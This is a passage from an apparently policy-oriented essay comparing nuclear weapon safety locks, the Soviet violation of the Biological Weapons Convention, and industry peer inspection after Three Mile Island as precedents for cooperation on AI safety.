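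Nobody could confirm such small figures by counting accidents. Sandia's engineers therefore designed an electrical safety system around two independent barriers, each of which should fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. A fierce fire could defeat both barriers at once, so the engineers added a component that fails early under heat and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. The system entered the stockpile in 1977.

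The first weapons with insensitive high explosives followed two years later. These explosives are much harder to set off by fire or impact and are used mainly to keep plutonium from scattering. The Drell panel estimated that a detonation of the older explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire without an explosion. But the safer material has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier and larger.

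### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Crash protection does not stop someone from using a weapon without permission. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in other NATO countries, some for use by allied forces. President Kennedy halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described what such a lock might do in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement that the United States control its weapons, and prevent American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis. The hardest aim was to make a stolen weapon useless to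 an organised group or a foreign state, which the locks of 1962 could not fully do.

According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They gave readiness priority. Wiesner answered that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. Commanders could also decide who held the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness that existed without locks. The locks were easier to accept because the government could make them as strict or as loose as it wished.

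Wiesner priced five versions of the programme. The smallest would cost $2.9 million and cover the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest, which covered all NATO weapons, whether in American or allied hands. Wiesner expected it to cost $23.4 million and to take until August 1964. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme at the top of the government's priorities in March 1963.

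Weapons that stayed under American control at home or at sea got locks more slowly. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) deferred a decision on long-range Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros because it feared not having the codes when a launch order came. The Air Force has denied this. In 1990 a submarine crew could still physically launch its missiles without an outside code, and the Drell panel asked whether the Navy should continue that practice.

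### Why old weapons stayed in service

In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not predict how likely any stockpiled weapon was to detonate in certain accidents. No accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, so senior officials decided they could study the matter further and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. The engineers disliked this approach and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their advice in principle in 1979, but the four were still a concern when Sandia reviewed the programme's history up to 1986.

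The short-range attack missile SRAM-A had a similar history. Bombers on alert at the runway carried the missiles with their nuclear warheads. A fire during an engine start, or a crash by another aircraft, might have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. Experts warned of the danger several times from 1974 onwards. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the problem became public.

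| Danger | Warning | Remedy | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed bombers crash on routine flights | Goldsboro, 1961 | Flights end, 1968 | 7 |
| A crash scatters plutonium | Strauss, 1958 | First weapons with insensitive explosives, 1979 | 21 |
| Older weapons lack modern safety devices | Technical fixes identified, 1973 | Modifications begin, 1984 | 11 |
| Fire or collision sets off a SRAM-A on the runway | First concerns, 1974 | Missile leaves alert bombers, 1990 | 16 |

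Some of these remedies had only begun by the dates in the table. At the start of 1990, about 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system and 25 percent had insensitive explosives. Most of the stockpile did not meet the criteria for modern weapons, and the panel wrote that weapons that failed the 1968 limits had been kept "for too long".

Lack of money explains part of the delay. The $23.4 million for the European locks covers one device on one group of weapons, so it does not show what share of the nuclear programme's spending went to safety. But according to the Drell panel, improvements to existing weapons had to compete for funding with the production of new ones, and the new ones came first. Designers aimed for the most explosive power per pound and the longest range, and "safety in general was not viewed with the same urgency".

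New weapons could also be less safe than the available technology allowed. In 1983 the Pentagon chose the older, more sensitive explosive for the W88, the warhead of the Navy's Trident II missile. The safer explosive would have meant somewhat weaker warheads, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The warheads surround the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could also detonate. A safer propellant would have shortened the range by less than 4 percent.

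Officials had judged that the safer explosive would bring only a minor benefit, since the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases. By 1990, better computer simulations had shown that accidental nuclear explosions were a greater risk for some warheads than experts had believed. Cheney still called the W88 safe "when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The panel wanted the government to reconsider the design while production was stopped. It also noted that crews could take the simple precaution of attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that an accident during loading could not set them off.

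The panel proposed to change who judged safety. The military service that would use a weapon chaired the main committees that reviewed it, and most of their members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The panel called this a conflict of interest. It proposed independent "red teams" to look for flaws, with access to the secretaries of defense and energy if the designers disagreed. It also wanted the two laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, to lead the reviews of each other's designs and compete to produce the safest possible warhead. The services would then decide how much loss of performance they could accept.

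By then the arms race was ending. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, found that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the United States had retired its older weapons. The government had been slow to repair those weapons, and a smaller arsenal allowed it to discard them instead.

### What the two rivals shared

The United States could add safety devices to its weapons without Soviet consent, but the two governments had to cooperate to avoid a war by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, which opened that August. Neither side had to give up a weapon or reveal a design, and either could use the line to explain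 an accident before the other reacted.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aircraft flew low over them, and crews pointed guns at the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks. It put no limit on the size of either navy. Each side could see when the other broke a rule because the ships were within sight of each other. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

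Neither side could observe the safety of the other's weapons in this way. In a separate 1971 agreement, each country promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but each judged its own safeguards. The promise was credible mainly because both had domestic reasons to keep it. It would be a weak model for a rule that one side wanted to break, such as the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

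The United States also tried to spread safety technology. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. Soviet locks would protect Americans too, by making an unauthorised launch less likely. Later attempts to help other nuclear states were more difficult. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons.

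In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the success of such transfers depends on the technology as well as on political will. Engineers can copy a simple lock once they know the idea, but a complex one requires practical knowledge that people pass on by working together, and rivals seldom trust each other enough to do that. The locks quickly became more complex. Wiesner's memorandum already recommended building future ones into a weapon's own electronics, where a foreign helper could hardly fit them without learning how the weapon worked.

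AI safety methods would differ in the same way. A company can publish a way of testing models for its competitors to use, but sharing a method that works only with detailed knowledge of a particular model would expose what the company most wants to keep secret.

### Good management or good luck

Despite these accidents, no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, another political scientist, examined how much credit the organisations in charge deserve for this by comparing two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to intervene. Scholars of "high reliability", who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, thought that organisations could run dangerous operations almost without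 accidents if leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people well and learned from mistakes.

Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons supported Perrow more. Organisations pursue other goals besides safety, and people who fear blame have reason to hide errors that others could learn from. Backups may also create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule belonged to a patrol over the base's missile warning station. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded in a crash at the base, it could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and headquarters might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

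Defenders of the system can point to the same accidents. At Goldsboro, the switch on the first bomb worked as designed. The Drell panel, though critical, praised the professionalism of the services and noted that no accident had scattered plutonium between the end of the armed flights in 1968 and its report in 1990.

But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1 percent in each year from 1945 to 1990, the country would still have had a 64 percent chance of avoiding one. At 5 percent a year, it would have had a 10 percent chance. The record cannot show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million, and the narrow escape at Goldsboro suggests that in 1961 it was not.

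The accidents that scattered plutonium stopped in 1968, nine years before the modern electrical safety system entered service and eleven years before the first insensitive explosives did. The early improvement therefore owed more to grounding the armed bombers than to either device, and grounding them required Strategic Air Command to give up some of its readiness.

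## Biological weapons: a shared ban that one side broke in secret

American and Soviet captains could see whether the other side was keeping the Incidents at Sea agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries had signed a month earlier, in April 1972, gave neither side a way to check compliance. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and then violated it for about two decades.

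### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. No treaty required this, and Moscow had offered nothing in return. Nixon said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics, which comes close to describing a shared hazard.

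His officials also had practical reasons. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and commanders had little use for a weapon that acted slowly and depended on the weather. Biological weapons were cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so a nuclear power had an interest in making them disreputable. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes the official judgement that biological weapons "lacked military usefulness".

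The decision is good evidence for Tegmark's view that a state will restrain itself out of self-interest, whatever its rival does. But the United States gave up little, because nuclear weapons could serve the same purpose. For Tegmark's plan to work, tool AI has to be a comparable substitute for AGI.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, wanted a treaty on them separate from the slower talks on chemical weapons. Its 1969 draft included a procedure for making and investigating complaints, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both kinds of weapon until March 1971, then agreed to a separate one on condition that it contained no verification. The United States and Britain accepted this condition because a ban without the Soviet Union would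 have been worth little.

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the ban on 5 August 1971, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, the lawyer Tuzmukhamedov writes. Leitenberg (2014) writes in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the final text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

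Even inspectors would have struggled to detect violations. The Convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much the same staff and equipment as one that makes weapons. The United States accepted these gaps because it had already given up its own biological weapons and expected a country that cheated to gain little from keeping them, but Soviet officials considered the weapons more valuable.

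### The programme behind the signature

At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of it, and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, ran the rest. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven of the production plants were meant to start work if the leadership expected a major war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff over 65 years, so the number at any one time was presumably smaller.

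Biopreparat took its orders from a directorate of the military's General Staff, but it could pass as a civilian organisation because the country had a large industry that made medicines and food supplements by similar methods. According to Zilinskas, the government classified the programme more strictly than its nuclear weapons, which were legal, and very few officials knew of it. Western governments also knew little. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the two historians as calling American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

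### Why Moscow cheated

Russia keeps the official records closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine the Soviet motive. The former weapons scientists they interviewed had all attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, where they heard that the Americans were still making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

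The United States had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that the programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

It is hard to say how much damage this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the historians' suggestion that the false stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the stories might have enlarged one part of a programme that leaders had already chosen to pursue.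 Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme, and Zilinskas thinks intelligence chiefs must have known that the real one had ended. The laboratory scientists were therefore probably more sincere in believing that the Americans were cheating than the people who gave the orders were.

Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want the programme. For decades Stalin and then Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of a crank theory of plant breeding, which left Soviet biology far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up, and reportedly told the Central Committee that genetic engineering had become vital to national defence. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark credited to Ovchinnikov, that the party would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

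Like Nixon's advisers, some officers in the defence ministry thought the old programme had achieved little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, won the argument. Zilinskas suspects he did so partly by claiming that the Americans had moved their weapons work into companies and universities. The General Staff also believed the United States was ahead in the arms race, and it feared a war with China. A weapon that no enemy had prepared for might improve the balance, and the chance of being caught looked small.

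### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, settled the matter with an investigation they began in Sverdlovsk in 1992. They worked out where patients had probably spent their days in early April, and nearly all those they could locate had been in a narrow strip running four kilometres from the facility to the edge of the city. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April, the day several victims from other districts first attended reserve classes at an army base inside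 the strip.

The investigators counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. A government list drawn up to compensate families has 68 names, but it includes three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and omits one unidentified victim.

They could not establish what had gone wrong inside the facility. Infection Control Today blames a faulty filter, based partly on the account of Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Alibek says one shift removed a clogged filter without logging it, and the next shift started work before it had been replaced. He was not there, and nobody has published the facility's records.

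For thirteen years, officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Meselson and several co-authors heard this explanation from visiting Soviet physicians in 1988 and found it plausible but wanted more evidence. Russia later backed away even from President Yeltsin's admission that the military caused the outbreak, though he had been the region's party chief in 1979.

| Date | Official account |
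|---|---|
| 1980 | Soviet journals report that people caught anthrax from livestock and meat |
| 1988 | Soviet physicians in the United States attribute 96 cases and 64 deaths to the same cause |
| From 1990 | Officials at the facility say that they were working on a vaccine and knew of no leak |
| May 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin says that the KGB has admitted military work was the cause |
| September 1992 | The head of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee doubts it |
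| Since 1999 | Russia says that the Soviet Union did only defensive research |

### What secrecy did to safety

The first patient on record fell ill on 4 April, and laboratories confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Meselson and colleagues' dates show that at least 21 of the 66 had died by the end of that day. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody what had caused the outbreak, not even the local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more people. It is unclear when the facility's commanders realised that something had escaped, so nobody can say how many more could have been saved.

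The false explanation also sent help to the wrong places. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' families and disinfected their kitchens, and officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. But 18 of the patients worked at a single ceramics factory downwind of the facility. If doctors had known about the leak, they could have started with the people who had been downwind on 2 April. Some of them did not fall ill until May, so there was time to protect them. From mid-April the authorities did offer a vaccine to 59,000 adults in the worst-hit district, and about 80 percent received at least one dose.

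Afterwards the KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records, so doctors elsewhere could learn little from the outbreak. Until 1992, anyone who judged the programme's safety by its admitted accidents would have missed the leak at Compound 19. Engineers in the American nuclear programme also had trouble getting accident data, but they knew the accidents had happened and could argue for better designs.

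The Convention was only one reason for the silence. The Soviet government had also hidden a 1957 explosion at a plutonium plant, though no treaty was at stake. But once the biological programme was illegal, an honest report of an accident would have been evidence of a breach. A ban that drives an activity into hiding without stopping it can therefore make that activity more dangerous.

### Would inspections have saved the ban?

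The United States complied with the ban without any inspections because it saw no use for the weapons. The Soviet Union broke the ban because it did see a use for them and had good reason to think nobody would find out. If Soviet leaders had thought the weapons would be disastrous for themselves, the lack of inspections would have mattered much less.

Inspections can reassure a suspicious government, as in an assurance game, or deter one that wants an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma. What we know about the Soviet leaders suggests that they mostly needed to be deterred. But if Zilinskas is right about how Smirnov won over the doubters, a right to inspect American companies and universities would also have weakened Smirnov's argument.

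The breach came to light in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Most of the agreements in the formal models could survive only a much shorter delay in detection. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew of it. His own officers were also lying to him about it.

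Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and that September Russia promised to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996, and in 2014 the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The United States and the European Union did gain access to the sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, where they paid to convert the work to civilian use.

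Tucker writes in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the treaty could not prevent systematic violations because it lacked a formal inspection system. Its members agreed at a special conference in 1994 to negotiate measures to strengthen it, according to Dando and Whitby (2025), who supported the effort from outside government. The talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

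VERTIC's *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins* replies that inspectors have already shown that the techniques work in Iraq, where they uncovered a weapons programme. But Iraq had just lost a war, and even with sweeping powers from the Security Council, the inspectors needed four years to extract an admission. The case shows that inspectors can find such a programme, but it is weaker evidence that a great power would ever let them search as thoroughly.

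### The states that complied

More than 180 states have joined the Convention, and few have demonstrably broken it. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while a member. Iraq built its weapons after signing the Convention but before ratifying it. Many of the other members never wanted biological weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's strength, and without inspections nobody can be sure that they have all complied.

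The ban still limited what a violator could gain. The Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with weapons that it denied having, so it gave up whatever deterrent value they might have had. Its cheating also did not restart the race. American officials suspected from 1980 that there had been a leak from a military site at Sverdlovsk, and in 1989 they heard a defector's account of the whole programme. But the United States did not resume making biological weapons, which it still believed it did not need.

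## Nuclear power stations: mutual inspection after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies have let inspectors into their plants since the early 1980s, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has never required countries to open their laboratories to inspectors. Many of the plant inspectors work for other power companies. The companies agreed to this because they had learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that one company's mistake could ruin business for all of them.

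### What the accident did to other companies

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, and one of its reactors began losing cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation reached the public, but the accident affected companies that had nothing to do with it. That spring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had other reactors by the same maker shut down for changes. It also issued no new operating licences until the following year.

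Regulators, voters and investors judged nuclear power as a whole, so the accident at Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear company's business, even though a damaged reactor in Pennsylvania cannot contaminate a power station in California. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's history of the period, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the industry leaders' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all.

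Better communication between companies might have prevented the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The commission called for stricter federal rules and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Rees sorted the commission's recommendations into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. In December 1979, two months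 after the commission reported, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to work on all four. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

The official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how an inspection worked at the time. A team had about 20 members. One third were permanent INPO staff, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it also watched crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to do only what a rule literally required.

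Borrowed inspectors know from their own jobs where crews are tempted to cut corners, and they bring good ideas back to those jobs. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A team now visits each site about every two years, and INPO's staff monitor operating data from all the plants between visits.

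When inspectors find a serious weakness, they document it and its causes and then work with the plant to correct it, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also circulates lessons from individual plants to the whole industry. Members must report the most urgent events within six working days, and they must act on the recommendations in INPO's two highest grades of event report. A company that kept quiet about an incident like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977 would now break the industry's own rules.

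Each site receives an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each year, INPO's president has met the chief executives alone and told them every site's grade. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot to the others, who could tell a good explanation from an excuse because they ran reactors too. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

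INPO does not publish the grades, arguing that plant workers speak frankly to inspectors only if they trust that the information will stay private. It does send its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect what each company pays for cover. A poorly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure, even if nothing goes wrong. However, because the grades are secret, people living near a plant cannot learn its grade, and independent researchers cannot check whether low grades predict accidents.

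If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, but only the NRC can revoke its licence. INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules it finds.

The Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's opinion carried far more weight once the plant was earning nothing. INPO's president sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the owner's two top executives soon left.

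### How much safety improved

INPO reports that American plants now run at a median of more than 93 percent of capacity, that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, and that workers' radiation doses are near record lows. Rees's publisher calls INPO a major force behind improvements in nuclear safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

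The improvement is well documented, but INPO's share of it is hard to measure. All the companies joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the companies changed their equipment and training to comply.

Inspectors can also miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. In 2003 INPO began reviewing plants for leaks of this kind.

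### Plants that had to compete

For INPO's first two decades, its members faced little competition. A power company usually had a monopoly in its area, and state officials set its prices to cover its costs and a reasonable profit. It could therefore pass much of the cost of safety on to its customers.

That changed in the late 1990s, when parts of the country opened their electricity markets. About half of the reactors went to independent producers, which had to sell at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

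The economist Catherine Hausman tested this fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at the reactors that companies sold with changes over the same years at those that stayed under price regulation. To use invented numbers, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others, she would attribute a fall of 2 to the sale and the other 2 to trends that affected every plant. She also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

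Hausman's measures included unplanned changes in power that indicated a malfunction, fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. She found reductions in all four at the sold plants relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold plants also produced much more electricity, so their reactors had more running time in which something could go wrong. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had put the increase in output at 10 percentage points.

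The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined competition's effect on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. They found a much smaller and less significant effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in the same journal with *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made the plants more dangerous, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small decline in safety.

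Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs the owner a great deal when the plant sells into a competitive market. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts, electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, and the owner saves only $10 per megawatt-hour when the reactor is off. The owner loses $720,000 a day, or $21.6 million in 30 days. A $1 million repair pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a 30-day shutdown by five percentage points. Regulated prices used to reduce this loss, so companies had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

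This reasoning applies best to faults that stop a plant from running, and less well to a catastrophe. The law limits what an owner must pay after a major accident, so others would bear part of the damage. Hausman also assumes a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money from a dangerous reactor until it broke down. An owner that planned to close a plant soon would have less to gain from repairs, whatever the regulator did.

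High revenue also gives an owner a reason to put off any inspection that requires a shutdown. The NRC wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of 2001 for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. The inspection that followed found the hole. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern for the company's finances had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

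All the plants, sold or not, belonged to INPO and were regulated by the NRC throughout the period. Hausman's study therefore shows only what happened when competition came to an industry that already had strict common standards.

### The same arrangement among rival states

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 made the problem international. Until then the nuclear world had been "split along Cold War lines", according to an executive of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. After the accident, operators on both sides concluded that a disaster in one country could turn the public against reactors everywhere. They founded WANO on 15 May 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. Its more than 125 members run more than 460 reactors, according to WANO's *Our history*.

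WANO, like INPO, sends teams of engineers from other operators to review a plant. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. In the 1990s, foreign engineers were visiting Russian power stations while Moscow was delaying visits to its military biological laboratories. Russia had little to hide at the power stations, risked no military advantage by allowing the visits, and could get help in return.

WANO has less power than INPO. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* explains that INPO can impose tighter sanctions because its members share one legal, economic and regulatory system. WANO has to work with dozens of national regulators, some much stronger than others.

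In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima power station in Japan off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the disaster on collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

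WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well people ran a plant, but a well-run plant can still have a sea wall that is too low. After the Fukushima accident, WANO extended its work to plant design and emergency preparedness. It also began giving chief executives a numerical score after each review, as INPO had long done.

Tokyo Electric's decision then hurt other operators. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was shut down. Camacho writes that the accident prompted Germany to abandon nuclear power and halted an expected revival in the United States. Companies in all three countries would have benefited if someone had made Tokyo Electric prepare for the tsunami, but WANO had not been checking for that danger and had no power to order a better defence.

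### When companies will police each other

The chemical industry shows that a common threat is not enough to make plants safer. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. They had good reason to fear one another's accidents, because the share prices of similar companies fell after each one. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King and his colleagues, who found that these falls became much smaller once the programme began. But King's other research found that the programme, though it had reassured investors, neither attracted more responsible companies nor made its members perform better.

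INPO could do more because its inspectors went inside the plants and a bad result had consequences. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes a direct way to punish members that break the rules as the most important condition for an effective programme. An operator with a bad grade faced questions from its peers and higher insurance premiums, and knew that the NRC could close the plant.

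Nuclear companies also lost little by helping one another. Before electricity markets opened to competition, a company in Ohio could teach one in Georgia to run its reactor better without losing customers. This is the main objection to using INPO as evidence that competitors can share safety standards. Even in open markets, nuclear plants compete largely with coal and gas plants, which cost more to run. INPO says its members still share safety information where they now compete, but not data about the power market.

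Oil companies, by contrast, bid against each other for drilling sites. The Deepwater Horizon inquiry thought oil companies needed a body like INPO, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the inquiry also saw differences between the industries that would make INPO hard to copy. AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so an engineer visiting from a rival could learn something of commercial value. Using outside evaluators, whom some developers have offered to admit, would avoid part of that problem.

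New reactor companies are now testing whether INPO's model can work among more direct rivals. Camacho reports that nine companies were in a federal programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. Only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors and the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee them.

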